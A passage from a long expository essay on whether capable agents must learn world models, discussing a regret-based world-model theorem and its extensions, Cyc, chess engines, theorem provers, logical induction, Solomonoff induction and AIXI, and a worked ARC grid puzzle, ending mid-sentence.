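More experience reduced the error throughout, but longer goals helped little beyond a depth of about 50. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's regret bound for any δ below 1. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average.

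These errors are larger than they look. The paper describes them as averages over every combination of state, action and result. The 20 probabilities that follow each action add up to 1, so guessing zero for every transition would give a mean error of 0.05. In the table, only agents with at least 5,000 steps have a lower error, and only with the deeper goals.

The agents were also model-based. Each built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, and the extraction procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test whether one could also be recovered from a model-free agent, such as a network trained directly to choose actions.

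### The good regulator theorem and selection theorems

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a similar claim in 1970. Their good regulator theorem is usually summarised by the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and Conant and Ashby interpret that fixed response as a model. But the response can be the same in every state. If closing the shutters always makes a room equally dark, a device that only closes them regulates the light perfectly but contains no information about the weather.

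Representation theorems such as Leonard Savage's show that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires, but those beliefs need not be accurate. The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent succeeds, rather than that its preferences are consistent, so its conclusion concerns the true probabilities.

In 2021, John Wentworth described a programme of looking for "selection theorems", which let us infer something about an agent's internal structure from its good performance. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, places his results in this programme. His paper is one of two from 2026 that extend the original theorem by weakening its assumptions.

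### Agents that toss coins or can't see everything

The original proof assumes that the agent is deterministic and always knows its state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. The agent may choose its flag at random, with probabilities that depend on the goal, and the observer looks for the point where green becomes more likely than red.

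If the robot can choose at random, the proof requires δ to be less than one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its flag succeeds half the time, whatever k is. That is at least half of the best possible rate, so the robot satisfies the bound with δ = 0.5, but its choices reveal nothing about the fish. When δ is below one half, the error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic robot. For a true probability of 0.3, 100 casts and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of up to 0.074, compared with 0.048.

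Cifuentes points out that the result for agents with limited senses holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind robot can wander and try actions at random, and without a deadline it will eventually have made its 100 casts at the pool. Its only real decision is still which flag to raise, and to make that decision well it has to know the probability of a fish. The goals refer to what really happens, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. If they referred only to what the robot observes, it wouldn't need to know how its world works. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents were penalized for being slow.

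Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that an agent has to master. The goal "at most k of 100 or more than k of 100" covers 2^100 sequences of successes and failures when written out in full. He shows that goals with only two alternatives, such as three successes in a row or seven failures in a row, are enough. He also shows that these goals make the error shrink faster, as (log n)/n.

### Average performance and memory

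Nayebi assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average over a set of test goals, not that it does well on every goal. Each test goal amounts to a bet between two outcomes. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability 0.8, and the agent chooses the worse side a fraction w of the time. It then wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, so its regret, measured as a fraction of the best possible 0.8, is 0.75w. If its regret on such bets averages 0.05, it must choose the worse side less than 7% of the time.

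Bets near 50–50 provide little information, because choosing the wrong side adds almost nothing to the agent's regret. Nayebi therefore has to assume that a fair share of the tests have lopsided odds in both directions. When the agent sees every state, he can recover approximate transition probabilities even if the agent randomises, but the guarantee is looser. For 100 tries and an average regret of 0.05, the simplest form of his bound allows a mean error of about 0.24, plus a small term of order 1/n.

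When the agent can't see everything, his theorem concerns the agent's memory. Suppose the pool looks the same whether or not there has been a storm, but the next cast catches a fish with probability 0.8 in calm weather and 0.2 after a storm. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both. If the two cases are equally common, it wins half its bets however it chooses, while a robot that remembered the storm would win 80%. The forgetful robot's regret is therefore 0.375, and any robot with much lower regret must remember the storm in some form.

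But correct bets don't always reveal the exact probabilities. Nayebi constructs pairs of partly hidden worlds in which the same bets are always best although the probabilities differ. An observer can recover the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, and then varying those odds, much as k varies in the flag question. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead assume that the world restarts from time to time, so that an observer can probe the agent repeatedly.

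### What "must have learned" means

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy contains enough information to determine the transition probabilities of its environment approximately. They write that such an agent "must have learned" a model of its environment, but the proof doesn't show how the information got into the policy, because it starts from a finished policy and assumes nothing about training.

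Suppose an angler had counted her catches at the pool, and the robot's makers typed 0.3 into a program that calculates binomial odds. The robot would raise the right flag for every k and satisfy the theorem without having learned anything. Richens and colleagues observe, when they compare their theorem with an earlier one, that a builder can construct an optimal agent by planning with a given transition function. The blind robot can't have learned about the fish by looking, so if it raises the right flags, somebody or something else must have supplied the number.

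The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses the information as a model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. In an environment like theirs, with 20 states and 5 actions, a robot could choose its actions from a lookup table. The environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, so about 200,000 entries would cover the flag question for each of them with 100 tries. If the table also had directions for getting from any state to any other, the robot could do everything the proof requires. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from the table and use them to plan for quite different goals, but the robot couldn't, because it would have no entries for those goals.

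If the robot had to handle every goal the theorem defines, a table would be too large to store. A basic goal can name any subset of the 100 state-action pairs, which already gives about 10^30 possibilities before the goals form chains. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, a forum post, similarly argues that real systems don't have the memory for a table like Blockhead's. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to have something more compact than a table, perhaps something that works like a model. But this is a separate argument about storage, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

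The term "world model" is also confusing because it has several meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply it to many different things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. In that loose sense, saying that an agent has a world model tells us little about it. The theorem is more informative because it specifies which probabilities an observer can recover and how large the error can be.

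The theorem strengthens the weak version of the requirement. The probability of catching a fish might have been different, so the evidence argument applies to it, and the match between the robot's choices and the pool must come from data somewhere. According to the theorem, a robot with long enough goals needs this kind of knowledge about everything its actions can do, apart from rare results. These probabilities are regularities, which the middle version needs and the search for the kit did not supply. To estimate a probability of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, somebody has to observe about 84 casts or derive the probability from a theory of fish. If the makers have done neither, the robot has to do one or the other itself.

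But "general" in the theorem means capable of many goals in one environment, whereas the middle version concerns an agent in environments that nobody has described to it. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their environment, which need to know more, including some causal structure. No deterministic robot could satisfy the regret bound on every new island from the moment it lands. It would have to choose a flag before its first cast, and when k is 50, whichever flag it chose would be certain to fail either on an island where every cast catches a fish or on one where none does. The theorem therefore describes an agent that already knows its island, and doesn't cover the period when a new arrival would have to learn about it.

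An owner can't tell from the flags how the robot got its number. A trained neural network, a planner with 0.3 typed into it and a table can all give the same answers, so the theorem doesn't support the strong version. The origin of the number would matter a lot, though, on a second island where the probability of a fish is 0.6. At first, a robot that had learned the old probability by counting might make the same mistakes there as one with the number typed in. After a few dozen casts, a robot that kept counting would start to correct itself, while the robot with the typed-in number would keep raising its flags as if the probability were 0.3.

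## Systems built from rules: Cyc, chess programs and theorem provers

The robot with 0.3 typed into it had one fact about one pool. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to type in all of common sense. His project, Cyc, is probably the most persistent attempt to give a machine broad knowledge without having it estimate that knowledge from data. Chess programs and theorem provers, by contrast, seem to avoid data because the rules of chess and logic already determine the answers to the questions they work on.

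### Writing down common sense

Lenat wanted Cyc to contain the knowledge that nobody bothers to publish. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, you can usually see someone's nose but not their heart, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. A program can't read well without such knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but it would refer to the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". A program can't work this out from grammar alone.

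Lenat thought a program needed common sense to learn from text, but also needed to learn to acquire common sense. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd decided to "prime the pump" by writing roughly a million axioms by hand. They expected that in the mid-1990s the program would start gathering further knowledge through reading and machine learning. Lenat therefore intended the hand-written rules as the foundation for a learner, although people often cite Cyc as an example of AI without learning.

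Cyc's knowledge consists of assertions in a formal language named CycL. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain why CycL has to be so expressive. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" look alike in English, but all Swedes have the same king but not the same mother, so CycL needs variables and quantifiers to distinguish the two. It also needs statements about other statements, to express things like what one government believes another wants.

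To find assertions worth entering, Cyc's staff looked through random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader to fill a gap. For example, anyone who reads that a horse went into a barn while its head was still wet knows that the head belongs to the horse. The staff would record that horses have heads and barns don't, then generalise as far as they safely could, in this case to "animals have heads".

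Good generalisations saved Cyc's staff a great deal of typing. Stating separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing, would have taken on the order of 100 million rules. Instead, the staff gave Cyc the Linnaean classification of species and one further rule, to assume that two groups don't overlap unless one is a subgroup of the other. Naturalists had produced that classification by studying animals for centuries.

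Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true only by default, and each belongs to particular contexts. For example, people usually can't see someone's heart, but a surgeon can during an operation. Cyc's builders originally gave every assertion a numerical certainty, but they didn't know the real probabilities, and Lenat reports that this becomes unmanageable when dozens of people make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Where they had no statistics, they settled for recording that one assertion was less likely than another.

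### One inference in Cyc

Lenat and Marcus illustrate this kind of reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The answer depends on six rules of thumb, which the reasoner handles as formulas. "People love their children", for example, becomes

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

or in words, if x is a person and the parent of y, then x loves y. The reasoner assumes the opposite of the statement it is testing and looks for a contradiction. With some of the smaller steps run together, the argument goes like this:

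1. Assume that the parent is not smiling.
2. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so the parent loves the daughter.
3. Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what, so the parent knows that the daughter is taking her first step.
4. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and it makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the parent is happy.
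5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the parent is smiling, which contradicts the first line.

The logic is valid, but the premises are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus describe the result as a strong argument rather than a proof. They acknowledge that long chains can go wrong. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and if each step held in 99% of cases, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in only 37%. Cyc has no probabilities for most of its rules, so it can't do this calculation.

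Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific ones. In a hypothetical example from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc would conclude that Fred speaks Basque at home. In reality, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish. Reasoning from stored rules is limited here because the premises are consistent with each other, and discovering that one is false would require asking the residents.

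### What Cyc achieved

By 1995, Lenat reported, Cyc had taken 100 person-years of work and contained about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written axioms. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of assertions. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that about 30 million assertions cost $200 million, which is less than $7 each.

Reasoning quickly with so much knowledge turned out to be as hard as collecting it. Nobody knows a fast general method of reasoning in a language as expressive as CycL, so Cyc relies on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, up from 20 in 1989. One stores the results of chained relations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working through dozens of links. Others apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. When Cyc got the right answers too slowly, the staff showed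 its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such long chains, and often turned their reply into a new reasoner.

Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. In principle it allowed unlimited deduction from true premises, but in practice it was almost useless. Lenat admits in a footnote to the 2023 paper that over a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. The team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

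Cyc did find uses. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had a database of patients' genomes and diseases, which yielded many unreliable correlations between the two. Given a correlation, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could account for it. In one case the chain ran from a mutation through a nearby gene, its protein and about ten further steps to early osteoporosis. Such a chain also yielded predictions, such as slightly raised levels of vitamin D, that researchers could check against the database. The hypothesis came from statistics, the explanation from rules and the test from more data. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another application, in which Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that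 people who sit next to each other know each other.

Lenat had expected Cyc to begin teaching itself from text by the mid-1990s, but it never did. Liu concludes that the project failed, since the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. It is hard to judge how good Cyc was at common sense. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to its aims, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could do. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed to outsiders. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the importance of frameworks beyond logic, but admits that he never managed to use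 it himself.

Lenat defended Cyc to the end of his life. In the 2023 paper, he argues that large language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, while Cyc can list every step of an argument and the source of every fact in it. He and Marcus add that the most basic knowledge is too obvious for people to write down, so a system trained on text may miss it. Their example is that people believe cats can breathe, and they report that ChatGPT got a question about this wrong. Language models have improved so much since then that individual mistakes from 2023 aren't strong evidence against the approach, but the argument that Cyc's reasoning can be audited doesn't depend on them. If a Cyc-like robot on the island wrongly believed that plants with white sap are safe, its owner could find the rule, see who had entered it and delete it.

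Lenat and Marcus propose combining systems like Cyc with language models. Cyc could generate millions or billions of commonsense statements to train language models on, and language models could translate English into CycL, which Cyc did not do well enough. They tried this translation with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on a sentence about touching a blue object on a certain date. The result looked nearly right at first glance, but it had the date doing the touching. They thought Cyc might repair such output more easily than it could translate English by itself. Lenat had once expected hand-written knowledge to make learning from text possible, but he ended up hoping that a network trained on text could help add knowledge to Cyc.

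Cyc fits the weak version of the requirement, because its staff had learned about noses, barns and daughters from experience. If it had become a general AI, it would have refuted or nearly refuted the middle version. Its failure to become one is some evidence for the premise that makers can't build in enough beforehand. The evidence would be stronger if Cyc had been an open project that many groups had tried to improve, because one company's secrecy, bad management or choice of logic could also explain much of what went wrong.

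### Chess programs

Chess doesn't have Cyc's problem of missing facts. Its rules are short, and they determine the value of every position. The value of a finished game is known, and all others follow by working backwards:

V(s) = the highest V(s′) if White is to move, or the lowest V(s′) if Black is

where s′ stands for each position that can follow s in one move, and a win for White counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. This procedure is called minimax. As with the thousandth prime, a program needs no evidence to find the result.

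Programmers have carried out this calculation for every position with up to seven pieces, starting from the checkmates and working back. Some of the wins in the resulting tables take more than 500 moves, and no human player would have found them. But the computer scientist John Tromp estimates that the whole game has roughly 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. A machine that examined 126 million positions a second would need about 10^29 years to cover them all.

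Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, looked a limited number of moves ahead, used an evaluation function to score the positions it reached, and applied minimax to the scores. It avoided much of the work through alpha–beta pruning. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level and is considering a second. As soon as the search finds a reply that wins a rook for Black, it can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight half-moves ahead means scoring 2.25 trillion positions. Pruning reduces this to about three million if the search always happens to try the best move first.

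The evaluation function draws on experience. Beginners learn that a rook is worth about five pawns, a figure based on who tended to win over centuries of games, not on the rules. Deep Blue's function added up the values of about 8,000 features, such as a piece's location and the safety of the king.

Deep Blue's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, report in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue* that they tuned the large majority of these values by hand. Popular accounts often claim instead that the values came from analysing thousands of master games. The builders used automated analysis in two places, and only one of these, for some of the weights on king safety, involved learning from expert play. Recorded games had more influence on the opening. When a game left the hand-made opening book, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves favoured in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games.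 Deep Blue was therefore mostly like Cyc, in that people made the estimates and typed them in.

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, received only the rules. It has a neural network with two outputs for any position, a probability P for each move and an estimate v of the final result. The network guides a tree search, which repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position and at each point takes the move with the highest value of

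Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result so far after that move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c controls how much it explores. Take c = 1, N = 100 and a position with two legal moves. The first has P = 0.6 and Q = 0.10 after 80 tries, so it scores 0.174. The second has P = 0.4 and Q = 0.05 after 20 tries, so it scores 0.240. The search tries the second move next, even though that move's average result is slightly worse, because it has tried it much less often.

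When the search ends, its counts are usually a better guide to good moves than the network's first guess. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, an essay on what neural networks do, explains that gradient descent then moves the network's probabilities towards the proportions in which the search chose the moves, and v towards the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search better.

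DeepMind trained AlphaZero's chess network on 44 million games that the program had played against itself. In a 1,000-game match against the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

AlphaZero is certainly a statistical learner, but it produced its data, 44 million games, by computation. The evidence argument doesn't establish a need for these games, because the rules already determine the value of every position. AlphaZero's network uses the games to learn to estimate those values, which would take far too long to calculate.

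Stockfish later moved in the same direction. Its programmers had written its evaluation function by hand, but for years they had accepted or rejected changes based on thousands of test games played on volunteers' computers, so the project already relied heavily on statistics. In 2020 they added a small neural network, trained on positions that Stockfish had scored with a moderately deep search. The network learned to estimate almost instantly what a longer search would find. According to the programmers, the new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one. In 2024 they removed the hand-written function altogether, but Stockfish still searches many millions of positions with alpha–beta pruning.

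### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argues from cases like these that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He names two such methods, search and learning, and chess is his main example of search. People sometimes cite the essay as a claim that learning from data beats everything else, which omits search.

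In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about the dangers of AI, two characters disagree about what the lesson implies. The pessimist takes it to mean that progress comes from pouring computation into optimisers that nobody understands. The optimist replies that programmers understand how minimax and pruning work, even though they never encoded how a grandmaster thinks about tactics. The optimist is right on this point, since a general method needn't be opaque.

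Deep Blue is an imperfect example of the lesson, because its builders put so much effort into those 8,000 features. Stockfish's later history is a better example. Cyc also fits well, since its knowledge grew with the hours its staff worked rather than with the speed of computers. But the lesson is a generalisation about which methods have won, so it doesn't show that learning is necessary. Half of it is also about search, which by itself needs no data.

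### Theorem provers

Mathematics seems to be the area where AI could most easily do without statistical learning. The AI researcher Walid Saba argues in Communications of the ACM that universal truths can never be learned from data. His examples include the circumference of a circle being 2πr, and the rule that if x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z. He argues that learning such truths with zero error would take infinitely many examples, so people must discover or deduce them.

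Saba is right that a proof gives a kind of certainty that a sample doesn't, but whether exact learning takes infinitely many examples depends on the learner's bias. The island robot found its rule exactly with 1,000 tests because its hypothesis class contained only 59,049 rules. Saba also counts the boiling point of water among the facts that don't depend on anyone's experience, arguing that people are simply told it, but somebody had to measure it first, and it is lower at high altitude. He suggests that much of this universal knowledge is in our DNA. If so, any part of it that concerns the physical world probably came from evolution, like rats' expectation that tastes signal nausea, and the weak version covers it.

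Pure deduction really can do without data if it has enough time. A computer can check mechanically whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, so a program could list all possible proofs in order of length and check them one by one. If a theorem has a proof, the program will eventually reach it. (If a statement has neither a proof nor a disproof, as Kurt Gödel showed of some statements of arithmetic, the program will run forever.)

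Theorem provers have the same problem as chess programs. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are 10 options at each, there are 10^20 sequences to try. Reliably narrowing the options to the two most promising at each step would leave about a million. So a prover with limited time needs a good way to predict which steps are worth trying.

A programmer can sometimes supply the guesses. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s, after about eight days of computing. The program had no training examples, but it favoured short equations over long ones, an inductive bias McCune had built in.

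### Betting on unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, presents a theory of how such guesses should behave. Standard probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start, because theorems are true in every possible world, so it can't represent someone who is 60% confident of a conjecture while trying to prove it.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price on a given day serves as the statement's probability. A slow but reliable process keeps proving theorems, which settles more and more of the bets. The market counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

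Suppose the statements are that the millionth digit of π is a 7, that the ten-millionth digit is a 7, and so on. Suppose also that the market prices each one at 30 cents long before anyone can compute the digit. As far as anyone can tell, the digits of π are as evenly spread as random ones, so a trader who keeps selling these shares receives 30 cents for each and pays out $1 about one time in ten. The trader gains 20 cents a share on average, and its total profit grows without limit. This can't happen in a logical inductor, so the price has to settle near 10 cents if no efficient strategy can predict the digits any better. Likewise, if an efficient rule picks out a series of theorems, the market learns to price them near $1, even if proving each one takes far longer than pricing it.

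The paper proves that a computer program can meet this standard. The program simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and each day finds prices at which all of them together can make almost no profit. It is much too slow for practical use, but it shows that a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to questions whose answers are already fixed by treating earlier results as data. This is broadly statistical, although none of the data concern the physical world.

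### Learned guesses with exact checking

AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, combines guessing with checking. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is code that a small, trusted program can verify. At each stage, Lean lists what remains to be proved. A neural network suggests the next steps, and Lean rejects any that don't follow. The network also estimates how far the proof has to go, and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's selects which suggestions to follow up.

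DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many variants. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, and each proof or disproof that Lean confirmed became an example for further training. Translation errors didn't matter much, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. For a very hard problem, the system generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

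At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest, though it took days instead of the hours that contestants have. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, which matters because Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the formal statement means the same as the English one.

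Geometry gives a more direct comparison between rules and learning. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, combines an engine that deduces everything it can from a diagram with a language model that suggests points and lines to add when the engine gets stuck. The model learned from 100 million examples made by running the engine on random diagrams. Of 30 Olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model.

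Later in 2024, however, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined a similar deduction engine with Wu's method, an algebraic procedure for geometry from the 1970s. Without any learning, the combination solved 21 of the 30 problems on an ordinary laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. So part of learning's apparent advantage came from the weakness of the rule-based system it was compared with. It helped that most of these problems translate into polynomial equations, for which exact methods exist, whereas much of mathematics has no such general method.

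Learning affects only which proof steps the system tries. A bad guess wastes time, but it can't make a false theorem pass the check. Cyc had no comparable check for most of its assertions, because a program can't verify that people smile when they are happy from the form of the sentence alone.

### When rules can replace data

Rules can replace data only if they describe the domain completely and there is enough computation to work out what follows from them. Seven-piece chess endings meet both conditions. So does draughts, which has 5 × 10^20 positions. In 2007, after computing on and off since 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The full game of chess and much of mathematics meet only the first condition, and everyday life meets neither.

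The practical consequences depend heavily on which condition fails. If only computation is lacking, a program can produce its own training data with nothing more than extra computing, as AlphaZero, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry all do. This doesn't work if facts are lacking. The island robot, for example, could practise on a billion simulated plants and learn nothing about the real ones beyond what its makers had put into the simulator.

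The robot couldn't use physics alone to predict what a plant's sap would do to a human body. The laws of quantum mechanics govern every molecule in the sap, but the robot would still have to analyse the sap to learn which molecules it contains. Even with a full list, nobody could calculate their effects on the body from first principles. The robot would have to rely on what happened to people who ate similar molecules, or on its test kit.

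## Learners that search for programs: Solomonoff induction and the ARC puzzles

A robot that has to learn about sap from its test kit still doesn't need a neural network. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner whose hypotheses are computer programs. It has no weights to adjust and follows no gradient, so it fits the middle version of the requirement but not the strong one. Nobody can build this learner, but researchers have built related, more limited ones and tested several on a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC.

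### Every program is a hypothesis

Solomonoff's learner sees a sequence of bits, x, and has to predict the next one. It considers every program that a general-purpose computer could run. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the probability of x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, apart from copies with useless bits on the end. If a computer received random bits as its program, one coin toss per bit, it would run a given program with probability 2^(−length), so M(x) is the probability that such a computer would print x. A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence with a 1 added. When a new bit arrives, every program that predicted the other bit drops out of the sum.

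A toy language keeps the arithmetic manageable. Suppose each program is a pattern of k bits that the computer prints over and over, preceded by k bits that state the pattern's length. A one-bit pattern makes a 2-bit program with weight 1/4, a two-bit pattern makes a 4-bit program with weight 1/16, and so on. The weights of all the programs add up to 1. After the data 0101, these programs remain:

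| Repeated pattern | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 0101 | 1/256 | 0 |
| 0101 plus one or more further bits | 1/256 in total | half the weight says 0, half says 1 |

The data has contradicted every pattern of one or three bits. The surviving weight is 18/256, and half of 1/256 is assigned to a 1 coming next, so the probability of a 1 is 1/36, or 2.8%. After two more bits of the same alternation, it falls to 1/548. The probability of a change soon becomes very small but never reaches zero.

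Suppose the sequence really does alternate forever, and count as error the probability that the learner gives to the wrong bit at each step. The errors begin 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.02, and add up to about 1.8 over the whole infinite sequence. The *Treatise* states the general theorem:

Σ (1 − M(next bit | earlier bits)) ≤ K · ln 2

Here K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. In the toy language K is 4 bits, which gives a limit of 2.77. A similar limit holds when the sequence is partly random, as long as some program can compute the probabilities. The items don't have to be independent, and the source's behavior can change over time.

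The theorem limits the total error but does little to restrict when it occurs. Suppose the sequence repeats one picture that takes a million bits to describe. The limit is then about 693,000, which is a weak guarantee on its own. The *Treatise* also gives a limit on future errors, which depends on how many extra bits are needed to describe the sequence to someone who has already seen part of it. After one copy of the picture, the instruction "repeat that" is enough, so few further errors are possible.

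### Why nobody can run it

The toy language is easy to compute with because each of its programs always prints another bit. In a full programming language, a program may run for a long time without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether it ever will. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives this as the reason that M is incomputable. A computer can approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far away it still is. A strict time limit on each program would avoid this problem, but there would still be too many programs to run. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years.

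The predictions also depend on the choice of programming language. Suppose a new version of the toy language reserves the one-bit program "0" for the sequence 01011111… and puts a 1 in front of every old program. After 0101, the learner would now give a 94% chance to a 1. If a 0 came instead, the special program would drop out and the predictions would return to their old values. Any program written in one language can run in another through a translator program, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to K. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that Solomonoff's method therefore succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language. That may take a very long time, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice makes the upper bound on the error as large as you like.

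The *Treatise* replies that such languages are unnatural, because someone would have to build a complicated sequence into them on purpose, but it admits that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists. Like every learner, Solomonoff's therefore has an inductive bias, which is in the language.

The usual defences of Solomonoff induction are that different programming languages eventually lead to the same predictions, and that computers can approximate the method. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these defences conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. Anyone who uses such an approximation may therefore lose the guarantee that the choice of language won't matter in the long run.

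Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent called AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that AIXI uses the standard equations for choosing the most rewarding actions, with Solomonoff's mixture in place of the unknown environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that no agent can earn more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, but that AIXI is not computable either. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore calls it more a theory or definition than an algorithm. A bad choice of language does more harm to AIXI than to a predictor, because an agent's beliefs affect what it observes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI expects zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy, so it never departs and never discovers that it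 was wrong.

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that the claim that AIXI is optimal is subjective, since it holds only if intelligence is measured with the same language that AIXI uses. He also disputes the preference for short programs. In his framework, which treats an agent as part of its environment, he proves that choosing the shortest description is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best performance. He proposes choosing the rule that constrains behaviour least while still fitting the examples, and reports experiments in which this worked better. A learner using either criterion still chooses its rules from examples, so the dispute is about which bias a learner should have.

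### A program search on one puzzle

The French AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, plus one input grid whose output the solver has to produce. One of the simplest puzzles in the public training set has two pairs. With a digit for each colour and a slash between rows, they are:

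| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 338 / 370 / 500 | 005 / 073 / 833 |
| Second demonstration | 552 / 100 / 000 | 000 / 001 / 255 |
| Test | 635 / 680 / 400 | ? |

Suppose a search program knows four operations: mirror the grid left to right, mirror it top to bottom, exchange rows and columns, and move every row down one place, with the bottom row going to the top. It tries the shortest combinations first:

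1. None of the four one-step programs turns the first input into the first output. Mirroring left to right, for example, gives 833 / 073 / 005.
2. Of the 16 two-step programs, two succeed. They mirror the grid both ways, in either order, which rotates it by half a turn.
3. Both programs also produce the second output correctly, so the search stops.
4. Applied to the test input, they give 004 / 086 / 536, which is the right answer.

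A program that simply stored the two outputs would also fit the demonstrations, but it would have no answer for the test. One way to reject it is the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which chooses the model M that minimises

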